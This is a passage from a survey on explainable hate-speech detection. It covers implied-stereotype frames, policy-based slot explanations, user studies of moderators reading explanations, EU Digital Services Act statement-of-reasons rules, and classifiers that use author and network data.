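A model can therefore get most of the score by naming the group and adding "are", whatever stereotype comes next. BLEU and ROUGE-L can also move in opposite directions. When GPT-2 named target groups on the development set, switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised BLEU from 74.2 to 83.2 but cut ROUGE-L from 64.6 to 33.7. GPT-2's ROUGE-L of 46.5 for implied statements on the test set is thus a poor guide to how many of them were right. The hand-picked errors are more informative, though there are few of them.

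### Adding the concept behind the stereotype

For the joke about the paper ball, the model needed the information that the subject was sport. *CO-STAR* (Kwon and Gopalan, 2021) added this kind of information to the frame. Crowd workers re-annotated 12,075 SBIC posts and gave each one a concept of at most three words, such as "athletic skill" for the paper ball. They also wrote the stereotype in a stricter form, consisting of a group, one of eight linking verbs ("are", "have", "can", "cause", "prevent", "want", "should" or "do"), and the rest of the claim.

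Kwon and Gopalan trained one GPT-2 model to write the concept before the stereotype, another to write it afterwards, and others to write only the stereotype. Given the remark "That's not what a real man would do", the concept-first model wrote "gender roles" and then "men should be masculine", which is close to the annotators' reading. For the same remark, the model of Sap and colleagues wrote that men are stupid.

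Writing the concept first can also mislead the model. One joke suggests hitting a Black child because the child has no father to tell. The concept-first model chose "domestic violence" and gave the implied stereotype as Black fathers being abusive. A model without concepts correctly identified the implied stereotype, that Black fathers are absent from their children's lives. GPT-2 can't go back and correct a wrong concept, so everything it writes afterward has to fit that concept.

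The argument for CO-STAR depends on examples like these. Kwon and Gopalan compared the outputs for 500 posts themselves, found that their models gave similar outputs for most of the posts, and discussed a handful that differed. Only one person annotated each post, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. Many annotations are also too vague to serve as explanations. "Name-calling", "racism" and "sexism" are among the most common concepts, and for 1,010 posts the claim about the group is just "marginalized for a joke". A moderator who read that would learn that the post was a joke about a group, but not what the joke implied.

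### Adding the speaker and the setting

What some posts imply depends on the context. "Your English is very good" is a sincere compliment from a language teacher to a student, but from a White man to a non-White colleague it can imply that non-White people aren't native speakers. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds descriptions of the situation, speaker and listener to the input. The output has seven free-text parts: the speaker's intent, the target group, the difference in power, the implication, the emotional reaction of the listener or group, their longer-term cognitive reaction (such as avoiding a particular teacher), and the type of offence.

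No existing dataset paired statements with such contexts, so they had GPT-3.5 invent them and write the explanations. Their corpus has 32,582 frames for 11,648 statements, which GPT-3 had written for an earlier dataset. For 97% of the explanations in a sample, at least two of three annotators judged the explanation likely. This shows the explanations are plausible, though people may accept a ready-made explanation that they would never have written themselves.

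Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model, CHARM, on these frames. All three annotators accepted 75% of its explanations when it had the context, and 67% when it had neither trained with context nor received any. A harder test used 172 remarks, mostly microaggressions, each with one context that makes it offensive and one that makes it harmless:

| Model | Accuracy | Offensive uses recognised | Harmless uses recognised |
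|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything offensive | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 99.4% | 11% |
| CHARM, 3 billion parameters | 66.5% | 98.8% | 34% |
| CHARM, 11 billion parameters | 71.4% | 96.5% | 46% |

The last column follows from the other two, since the set is half offensive and half harmless. GPT-3.5 treated almost every remark as offensive. When a professor told a student "Wow! You're so articulate!!", the model inferred that people of colour are not typically articulate, although the context didn't mention race. The largest CHARM model did better but still treated more than half of the harmless uses as offensive.

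On a real platform, moderators seldom know who the speaker and listener are. Zhou and colleagues chose not to infer the identities of real authors, and they warn that labels such as "a White person" encourage the idea that all members of a group are alike. The test shows that context can reverse an implication, but a platform would still have to find that context.

### Describing the wording without interpreting it

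Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, by contrast, avoid interpretation as far as they can. Drawing on research into how language passes on stereotypes, they have a language model answer questions about a sentence's form. The model determines whether the sentence names a social group, whether the name is a noun, and whether it is neutral or negative. It also determines whether the sentence refers to the whole group or one person, whether it describes a lasting trait or a single event, and whether it offers an explanation. In "Women can't drive in the rain", "women" is a neutral noun for the whole group and the claim describes a lasting trait, which makes the stereotype strong.

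Two annotators answered these questions for 100 sentences about race or gender and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96. SBIC's annotators agreed far less, because it is harder to agree on what a post implies than on whether a word is a noun. Llama-3.3-70B matched the two annotators' agreed answers 81% of the time, and GPT-4 matched them 83% of the time.

Görge and colleagues then fitted a linear formula that combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1 for the strength of the stereotype. The score differs from human ratings by only 0.05 to 0.07 on average, but most of the scores lie in a narrow range, from 0.3 to 0.7. The formula also can't distinguish between sentences with the same form. It gives 0.514 both to a sentence praising Jamal's athletic play and to "Ben's mom said no because Jeremy is black", though people rated the first 0.324 and the second 0.626.

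The method also misses implicit abuse by design. A sentence that names no group scores 0. The bike post mentions "immigrants" in its first sentence, but the accusation is in the second, which refers only to "these idiots". That isn't a social group, so the accusation would score 0 if each sentence were analysed separately. The remark about hiring women names a group but attributes no trait to it, and the method has no way to record the trait that readers infer.

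### What newer language models achieve

Large language models can write implied statements without training on SBIC. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) had a graduate student with a journalism degree rate statements from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. For consistency with the post, the average was 4.1 for GPT-4's statements, 2.9 for the SBIC annotators', and 1.9 for those of a small model fine-tuned on SBIC. The paper calls this score "faithfulness", but it does not show why a classifier flagged the post. In a separate ranking, two of the paper's authors both preferred GPT-3.5's statement to the annotators' in 65.9% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 60.6%.

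The annotators had written short phrases to a pattern, which scored 2.6 for fluency against GPT-4's 4.6. Raters may prefer a well-formed sentence even when asked only about accuracy, which would favor GPT-4. Still, by 2023 generic stereotypes like those GPT-2 produced were no longer typical. The researchers couldn't interpret the scores from BLEU and two similar measures, partly because a statement scores lower for differing from the annotators' version even when it improves on it.

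Recognising that a post implies something is a separate skill, and results on it are more mixed. Spliethöver, Knebler and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Prompting*, asked models only whether an SBIC post is biased against a group. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of 0.831 with the best single prompt and 0.842 when a second model chose a prompt for each post. On another set of stereotypes, the same Llama model scored between 0.483 and 0.817 depending on the prompt. They also found that the bias label in the released SBIC data appears to be reversed, with 1 meaning no bias, so a developer who relied on the column's name would train a classifier to give the opposite answers.

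*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that ordinary prompting found only 42% to 59% of posts expressing implicit hate against one of six groups. The paper's own system, in which the model can consult other agents, found 75%. Its remaining errors include stereotypes that require social and political knowledge to recognise. The statements that impressed the raters in 2023 were all about posts already known to be hateful. A model may be able to state the stereotype in such a post but miss the same post when nobody has flagged it.

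Recent work often reduces the frame to a single label. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses implied statements to train a classifier but tests only whether the classifier separates hateful posts from others. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) likewise reports classification accuracy on SBIC. Other researchers have trained models on SBIC to write longer reasoning.

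New datasets that keep a frame can change its contents. *HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,530 comments that spread hate through debunked rumours, and gave each a target, an intent and an implication. Here "implication" means a likely social effect, such as public anger against a country, not the stereotype. GPT-4 wrote the explanations using fact-checking articles, and two reviewers checked 10–15% of each batch. A model that scores well on this dataset produces explanations like GPT-4's, which may differ from those a person would write.

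### Words in the author's mouth

A frame attributes an unwritten claim to a post's author. Suppose a company proposes dropping an entrance exam to recruit more women, and an employee replies that it shouldn't lower its standards to do so. The employee may believe that women pass the exam as often as men and object only to dropping it. A notice saying "Your post implies that women are less qualified" would then accuse the employee of an opinion they don't hold. SBIC's annotators had to supply at least two stereotypes for any group they named, which makes such mistakes more likely. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake when it interpreted the professor's compliment.

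Zhou and colleagues partly answer this by describing the implication as close to the meaning that the listener or the targeted group receives, which may differ from what the speaker intended. On this view, the frame doesn't describe the employee's beliefs, and annotators can use the separate question about intent to record that no offence was meant. Sap and colleagues are less careful. They introduce the hiring example as an implication "intended by the speaker", but the employee would deny intending it.

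It is more defensible to treat the implied statement as the meaning readers take from a post, but that leaves open which readers. SBIC can't be used to compare how women and men hear the hiring remark, and nobody measured whether its annotators agreed on the stereotype. Context would settle some cases, including this one, because a moderator who saw the proposal about the exam would read the reply differently. Görge and colleagues avoid the problem by describing only the wording, so a moderator can't learn from their method what the remark implies.

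Sap and colleagues suggest showing frames to users or moderators "to consider and verify", and Zhou and colleagues oppose using theirs to suppress speech without human oversight. Oversight helps only if the moderator treats the statement as a suggestion, and a fluent sentence that names a familiar stereotype is easy to accept. Experiments with moderators have begun to test this risk. The wording of the notice sent to the post's author also matters. "Many readers will take this to mean that women are less qualified" is a claim about readers, which the author can dispute by pointing to the conversation, while "You said that women are less qualified" is false whatever the author meant, because the post does not say it.

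## Policy-based explanations and the moderators who read them

A moderator has to decide whether a post breaks the platform's rules, but a classifier trained on labelled posts isn't given those rules. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) illustrates the problem with the posts "Immigrants are parasites" and "Artists are parasites". Under a policy modelled on Facebook's, only the first is hate speech, because the policy protects immigration status but not profession. Nobody could infer this distinction from a few labelled examples, so the paper's model has to decide whether a post violates a particular policy and identify the words that do so.

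### Turning a rule into slots

The method comes from software that interprets spoken or typed requests. Given "Call John", the software must recognise the intent (making a call) and fill a slot (the contact, John). Calabrese and colleagues treat each policy rule as an intent, with slots for the things a post must contain to break the rule.

The rule against derogation has three slots: a target, a protected characteristic and a derogatory opinion. For dehumanisation and threats, the third slot holds a dehumanising comparison or threatening language instead. The rule against supporting hate crimes has only two slots, one for a hateful person, group or event and one for the expression of support. An extra slot, negative stance, records words with which the author rejects a hateful claim. The verdict then follows from a fixed test:

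a post is hateful if every slot of at least one rule is full and the negative stance slot is empty

Applied to the post about the bikes and three variations on it, the derogation rule gives these results:

| Post | Target | Protected characteristic | Derogatory opinion | Negative stance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More immigrants on our street. Lock up your bikes, these idiots never buy their own. | immigrants | immigrants | these idiots never buy their own | (empty) | Hateful |
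| The same post about students | students | (empty) | these idiots never buy their own | (empty) | Not hateful |
| It's nonsense to say that immigrants never buy their own bikes. | immigrants | immigrants | never buy their own bikes | It's nonsense | Not hateful |
| Immigrants opened a bakery on our street. | immigrants | immigrants | (empty) | (empty) | Not hateful |

The explanation determines the verdict, so it is faithful to that last step by construction. Sap and colleagues' GPT-2 model, by contrast, generated its verdict before the stereotype. A policy-based explanation still doesn't show how the network chose the words for each slot. A network that reacts only to "immigrants" could flag the bakery post by putting "opened a bakery" in the slot for derogatory opinions, but a moderator would notice that error immediately, since opening a bakery isn't an insult.

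Slots help less with implicit abuse because the moderator would still have to infer what the marked words imply, as with the spans in STATE ToxiCN.

### The PLEAD dataset and its scores

Calabrese and colleagues created PLEAD, a dataset for training a model, by having crowd workers mark the slots in 3,535 English posts, about a quarter of which are not hateful. The posts came from an earlier project in which people wrote sentences to fool a classifier, so many of the harmless ones lack just one slot or quote hate speech to reject it.

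Three people annotated each post. In hateful posts, the spans they marked as derogatory opinions overlapped by only 46% on average, but an expert who reviewed half of the annotations approved 93.5% of the ones for derogatory opinions. Annotators can mark different spans and both be right, because a post may contain two insults.

The model is built on BART, a network that turns one text into another. It first generates a sketch listing the slots it predicts for the post, then processes the post again together with the sketch to fill those slots. Training adds a penalty for sketches that lead to the wrong rule. In the table, tree F1 measures how well a model found the right slots and filled them with the right words.

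| Model | Tree F1 | Whole tree correct | Right rule (F1) | Hateful or not (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, labels only | – | – | – | about 80 |
| BERT, tagging each word | 35.3 | 0% | 52.4 | 76.8 |
| BART | 41.5 | 6.0% | 51.8 | 62.9 |
| BART with sketches | 51.9 | 13.6% | 55.1 | 69.5 |
| BART with sketches and the penalty | 53.0 | 13.9% | 57.2 | 74.8 |

The full model scores about five F1 points lower on the verdict than a classifier that gives no explanation. Calabrese and colleagues argue that the classifier's higher score is misleading. They trained RoBERTa five times with different random starting values. Two runs had the same F1, 80.7, but one correctly left 63% of friendly sentences that mention a group unflagged, and the other only 23%.

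However, the slot model doesn't clearly solve this problem. On a test that alters posts using patterns from the training data, it scored 45.8, slightly below RoBERTa's average of 49.2. The researchers point out that some of these alterations make a harmless post hateful, so the test wrongly counts the model's answer as an error.

The model also fills slots with words that aren't in the post. It named "women" as the target of a sentence about sexually active couples, and "apes" in one about keeping foxes out. In posts about several groups, it often attached the insult to the wrong one.

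More recent systems take the policy text as input. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives a model the policy and a post, then asks for a decision, followed by two or three sentences of explanation with exact quotations from the policy. A moderator can check the quotations against the policy, but the model chooses them after making the decision, so the quoted passages may not be what led to it. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) represents rules as graphs that include exceptions and conditions, such as content that a platform allows behind a warning screen. PLEAD's slots cannot represent most of these exceptions and conditions.

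### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether such explanations help professionals. They recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, none of them new to the job, and had each one judge 2,400 PLEAD posts, 800 in each of three settings:

- Post only.
- Generic explanation: the post with the text of the rule it supposedly breaks.
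- Structured explanation: the post with its slots marked in the text, such as the target and the dehumanising comparison.

The order of the settings varied between moderators, and none of them saw the same post twice. The researchers recorded the time spent on each post and compared the verdicts with PLEAD's labels.

The explanations came from PLEAD's human annotations, because those from the best available model would have been wrong too often to test whether correct explanations help. To keep the task realistic, the researchers added simulated errors. In each setting, 80% of the posts were hateful and had a correct explanation, 10% were hateful and had a wrong one, and 10% broke no rule but had an explanation that wrongly described a violation.

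Structured explanations saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post (standard error 0.32), or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. Generic explanations changed the average by 0.02 seconds, indistinguishable from zero.

The effect on speed varied widely between moderators. With structured explanations, 36% of them became significantly faster, 52% showed no clear change, and 12% became slower. The three who slowed down had all seen this setting first, when they were still getting used to the posts. Order can't easily explain the overall gain, because it varied and structured explanations came first slightly more often than the other settings.

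In a survey afterwards, only 8% of the moderators said they used the generic explanations consistently, while 80% looked at them when in doubt and 12% ignored them. This may explain why the generic explanations had no effect. The moderators already knew the rules, so they learned little about the post from a paragraph of policy. 60% used the structured explanations consistently, and 84% preferred them to the other settings.

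Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts that came with false accusations. That is reassuring, but accuracy was measured against PLEAD's labels, which are an imperfect standard for judging professionals whose decisions the platform treats as correct. Moderators also had limited room to improve, since the best already agreed with the labels on 92% of posts without explanations.

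The experiment can't show that a real system would save time. Its explanations were more accurate than any model's at the time, yet moderators still complained about the errors. It also covered only English text, and 48% of the moderators found the posts different from those they normally review. Moderators said their regular work is difficult because of slang, unknown words and symbols, and missing cultural context. Marking the slots doesn't explain these terms or provide the context, so the researchers suggest adding free-text explanations for complex posts. These might improve accuracy but wouldn't save time.

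### Highlights from a classifier that is often wrong

Moderators also need to notice when a classifier is wrong. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether highlighted words help with this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They chose 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, deliberately including many that their classifier had misclassified, and had 54 people rate each one. Another 480 people then guessed what share of the raters had found a comment toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. Each correct guess earned five cents.

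There were six conditions with 80 people in each, and the four main ones gave these results:

| What participants saw | Correct | Guess too low | Guess too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Classifier's prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

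None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Participants who saw the prediction agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and highlights didn't make them more selective about when to agree. The prediction also slowed them down, but adding highlights removed that delay.

Highlights shown without a prediction led people to underestimate toxicity more often and overestimate it less often. Carton and colleagues think readers focused on the highlighted words and overlooked evidence elsewhere. The classifier highlights little or nothing in a comment it labels harmless, so when it misses an attack, the lack of highlighting can falsely reassure the reader.

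The highlights were unusually faithful, because the classifier makes its prediction from the highlighted text alone, but that wasn't enough to help people catch errors. Highlights from a simple list of toxic words worked about as well, which suggests that participants used the highlights mainly to decide where to look. The task may also have been a poor match for this kind of explanation, because highlights can show which words might offend but not how many people will take offence.

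### Showing people the implied stereotype

*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) instead gave people the target group and implied stereotype from a Social Bias Frame. For a post that asks for a boy to carry something out because it is too heavy for the person addressed, the explanation is that the post implies women are physically weak. For harmless posts, the explanation is why the post may look offensive but isn't, for example that it contains swearing but no prejudice.

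In the experiment, 454 crowd workers acted as moderators and chose one of four actions for each of 30 posts, from allowing it to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The experiment compared four conditions: no explanation, the target group alone, an explanation by GPT-3.5, and an explanation written by two of the researchers. The table gives the share of correct actions.

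| Explanation | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Target group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Researchers | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by more than seven points on both kinds of difficult post and made no real difference on easy ones. GPT-3.5's explanations did not improve accuracy overall, because a loss on harmless posts offset a small gain on subtly toxic ones.

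Wrong explanations account for part of this. Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations for the subtly toxic posts were correct. One post was a joke that in Alabama a dating site and a family history site are the same website. The joke implies that people there marry their relatives, but GPT-3.5 described it as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the participants who read GPT-3.5's explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation and 60.0% of those who read the researchers' version.

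The gain from the researchers' explanations is probably close to the best this format can offer. The researchers selected posts whose labels they agreed on and wrote the explanations themselves, so each explanation hinted at the right answer. A moderator working on new posts would not have that hint. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 got 80% of the subtly toxic posts right. Newer models may come closer to the human-written explanations, but checking this would require a new test with readers.

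Explanations also slowed people down, raising the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15 in all three conditions that included them. Reading time can't fully account for this, because one condition showed only the target group, which was a word or two. Zhang and colleagues take the delay as a sign of more careful thought. If so, careful thought alone didn't improve accuracy, since people who saw only the target group took about as long as those in the other two explanation conditions but were no more accurate than people who saw no explanation.

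### Persuasive reasons for either verdict

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced explanations for both the right and the wrong verdict, whereas GPT-3.5's errors in the previous experiment were accidental. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, half of which a majority of annotators had called hateful, and prompted GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and why it wasn't. Some prompts asked for a short reason and others for step-by-step reasoning. The 2,400 participants, all in the United States, rated the tweets' hatefulness from 1 to 5, with different people rating each tweet with and without explanations.

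| What raters read | Average rating, non-hateful tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short reason why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short reason why it isn't | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short reasons | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step reasons why it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step reasons why it isn't | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both sets of steps | 3.13 | 4.11 |

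A short argument for the wrong verdict moved raters' average score by 0.48 points on non-hateful tweets and 0.39 on hateful ones. Step-by-step versions of such arguments had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-3 had to give convoluted reasons, which raters found less sound.

One tweet told the platform to ban Nazis before worrying about the writer's own posts. Three people rated it 2, 2 and 4 without an explanation, so most of them considered it harmless. GPT-3 generated the explanation that the tweet plays down the severity of Nazi ideology, and three other people who read this rated the tweet 4, 1 and 4.

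The paper reports that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, meaning that the majority verdict differed from the one other raters reached without an explanation. With only three raters per tweet, some verdicts would have differed between groups anyway, and the experiment had no second group without explanations to measure how many. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that the explanations persuaded people.

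Presenting arguments both for and against a tweet being hateful left the averages almost unchanged, and Wang and colleagues recommend this as a safeguard. When the arguments were written step by step, this format led to the fewest changed verdicts. But the two arguments together averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 raters never scrolled down to read all of the text. A busy moderator might not scroll down either, and would then see mainly the first argument, which said that the tweet was hateful.

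Newer models write better explanations, but these can still lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which studied general questions rather than hate speech, an explanation made people more accurate when the model's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an explanation and no sources, people answered correctly 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong. They also found answers with explanations more satisfying, whether or not the answers were correct.

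### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Readers | Explanation | Effect on verdicts | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | Crowd workers | Highlights, shown with a prediction | No gain in accuracy | 11.9 → 10.0 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Crowd workers | Stereotype by GPT-3.5 | No overall gain | 10.6 → about 15 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Crowd workers | Stereotype by researchers | 4.7 points more accurate | 10.6 → about 15 seconds |
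| Wang and colleagues | Crowd workers | Arguments by GPT-3 | Ratings moved towards the argument | Not compared |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Professionals | Marked slots | No clear change | 18.1 → 16.8 seconds |

The difficulty of the posts explains part of the pattern. An explanation can improve a verdict only if the reader would otherwise have been wrong, which is why the researchers' stereotypes helped with subtle posts but not with easy ones. PLEAD's posts were difficult for classifiers, but experienced moderators could judge most of them without help, so explanations could mainly make them faster.

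Expertise probably matters too. The Snapchat moderators knew the policy well and were told to judge the post, not the explanation. The crowd workers in Wang and colleagues' study had no such training and gave a personal rating, which is easier to influence than a decision about a written rule. But no experiment gave the same explanations to both groups, so the professionals' apparent resistance to wrong explanations could also come from the format. Readers can spot a wrongly marked slot by looking at the post, but they may have no quick way to check a claim in a fluent paragraph.

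Whether an explanation is correct has the clearest effect. People who read GPT-3.5's stereotypes or GPT-3's arguments moved towards whatever the text claimed. The Snapchat result is less of an exception than it seems, because half of the simulated errors were wrong explanations for posts that really were hateful, so a moderator who trusted one would still have reached the right verdict.

These results support using marked slots for routine decisions and a written implication for posts whose meaning is unclear. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts. A platform would then need a way to recognise difficult posts, and a model's explanations are also most likely to be wrong for those posts.

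### What European law requires

The moderator isn't the only reader. Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post must send the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement has to cover:

- the restriction and, where relevant, how long and in which territory it applies;
- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on;
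- whether it used automated means;
- the law or the term of service at issue, and why the content falls under it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies two purposes for the Act's duties to explain. General information about how the filters work helps people avoid posting forbidden content, and reasons for a particular removal help them contest it.

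The Act requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that the Act sets no benchmark for this, so platforms decide how much detail to give. Platforms also submit their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of these statements from just eight large platforms.

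Many of the reasons are generic. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that 99.8% of decisions were based on a platform's own terms rather than the law, and that Facebook gave a single standard reason for all the content it reported as illegal. In the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) for a removal from the online game Hotel Hideaway, the entire explanation is "Use of profane language is not allowed." The user can't tell which words broke the rule. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint against Facebook that generic or vague justifications don't satisfy Article 17.

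Structured explanations fit the legal requirements fairly well, because they connect specific words to a specific rule. For the bike post, a notice could read:

> We removed your post because it breaks our rule against insulting people for their immigration status. The post refers to "immigrants" and insults them with "these idiots never buy their own". Our software flagged the post, and a moderator confirmed the decision. The removal is permanent and applies in every country. You can appeal here.

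Highlighted words alone would not show the author of a post which rule it broke. Naming the stereotype the post implies would help its author understand why the rule applies, particularly if the post contains no insult. The system in *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) combines lists of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek with a language model that looks for attacks on groups, and merges the results into one explanation. Human evaluators rated these explanations highly and preferred the system to language models alone, but such ratings measure only how plausible the explanations seem.

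The law refers to facts "relied on", which suggests that a notice must give the actual reason for a removal, not just a plausible one. If software removed the bike post without human review because it contained "immigrants", a notice that gave the insult as the reason would be false. The same notice would be true if a moderator had read the post and removed it for the insult, even though the software had flagged it because of that word.

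### A principal reason from a fixed list

Mishra and colleagues proposed pairing highlights with a reason from a fixed list of the platform's norms. Similarly, United States credit law has long required lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. A fixed list is quick to use, easy to translate and consistent between moderators. It also prevents a language model from generating a persuasive reason that has no basis in the rules.

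The European database already works partly like this, since platforms must assign each decision to one of 17 categories. But the category "Illegal or harmful speech" is too broad to help someone appeal. In an early analysis, *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), this category accounted for 28.5% of all decisions. A list as specific as PLEAD's rules would at least distinguish a threat from an insult, and the marked words would show which part of the post the rule was applied to.

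*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that choosing which factors to disclose gives the decision-maker considerable power. A platform could name the reason easiest to defend and leave out one that mattered more. Such explanations also rely on the person being able to act on them and on the system staying the same. An author who edits a post to comply with the notice could still have it removed again after the platform updates its classifier.

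A list of broken rules also covers only the content of the post. If the author's earlier posts or contacts raised the classifier's score, the platform relied on those too, and the author would need to know that to contest the decision.

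## User and network data in the explanation of a decision

The same words can be abuse from one person and a joke from another, so researchers have long given classifiers information about a post's author. Attributions can show how much that information affected a decision.

### Three ways to represent an author

In the position paper that proposed the four properties of an explainable method, Mishra and colleagues sort the systems that use author data into three kinds:

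- Profile features are facts such as age, gender, location or number of followers, which developers choose by hand and turn into numbers.
- Embeddings of past posts are lists of numbers in which a neural network summarises what the author has written before.
- Position in a social graph is an embedding of the author's place in a network whose nodes are users and whose links are follows, retweets or replies.

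A classifier can also use an author's past posts without a neural network. *Profiling Users by Past Tweets to Improve Hate Speech Detection* (2020) treats everything an author has written as one long document, whereas the closest earlier work only counted the author's obscene words.

Profile features are the easiest to explain, because a moderator can understand "this account is three days old". Readers can't interpret the individual numbers in an embedding, so an explanation usually has to treat the whole embedding as a single item, such as "earlier posts" or "network".

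### How a graph network passes information between neighbours

Mishra, Del Tredici and colleagues (2019), in *Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built a graph of 1,875 Twitter users and their 16,202 tweets. A link joins two users if either follows the other, and joins each tweet to its author. Every node starts with a list of words. For a tweet these are its own words, and for a user they are the words of all the user's tweets. A graph convolutional network then updates each node by mixing in its neighbours' numbers:

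O⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(Ã O⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ⁱ⁾)

O⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the values for all the nodes after layer i, W⁽ⁱ⁾ holds learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Ã sets how much each node takes from each neighbour. For linked nodes a and b, this factor is 1/√(d_a × d_b), where d is the number of links a node has, including one to itself.

Suppose Ana's only post is "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street", and she follows Ben, whose only post is abusive. The graph is a chain from the bakery post to Ana to Ben to Ben's post. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits W and σ and gives each node one number, which is 1 if its words are abusive and 0 if not.

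| Node | Links, counting itself | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery post | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ben's post | 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

In the first layer, Ana's number includes a third of Ben's. In the second, the bakery post's number includes 0.41 of Ana's. The post's number therefore slightly reflects Ben's abuse, even though Ana has never written anything abusive. In a real network, the learned weights can strengthen or weaken this effect.

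The 2019 system has two layers and learns its weights from the labelled tweets. The researchers took 200 numbers per user from the first layer as that user's profile, then gave a simple classifier the profile and the characters of the tweet. Overall F1 was 78.75 with the text alone and 85.42 with the profiles added. Profiles from node2vec, an older method that uses the links but not what people write, gave 84.18.

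One tweet asked who would win the people's choice in an Australian cooking show. The classifier with node2vec profiles labeled it sexist because people connected to its author had posted sexist tweets. Researchers call this kind of error guilt by association. The classifier labeled the tweet correctly with the graph network's profiles, which also reflected what the author had written, but the bakery example shows that a graph network can make this kind of error too.

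### The gains reported from 2016 to 2021

The 2021 position paper by Mishra and colleagues reviews the results up to that year. Many of them come from one collection of about 16,900 tweets, which Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, labeled as racist, sexist or neither.

| Year | Information about the author | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Gender | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | F1 73.89 → 73.93 |
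| 2017 | An embedding for each user | Comments on a Greek news site | AUC 79.24 → 80.71 |
| 2018 | The author's recent tweets and similar tweets by others | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | F1 70.3 → 77.4 |
| 2018 | node2vec profile | Waseem and Hovy's tweets, sexist class | F1 72.09 → 82.75 |
| 2019 | Graph network over retweets | A larger Twitter collection | F1 up 5 points |
| 2021 | Graph of the conversation, in place of the text | A French gaming site | F1 81 → 89 |

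AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random abusive comment above a random harmless one. The rows use different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the richer representations mostly brought larger gains. The review credits this partly to homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. In *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, however, Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018) found no correlation between hateful text and the characteristics of the users who wrote it. User features brought only slight gains on datasets in three languages, with network features helping most consistently.

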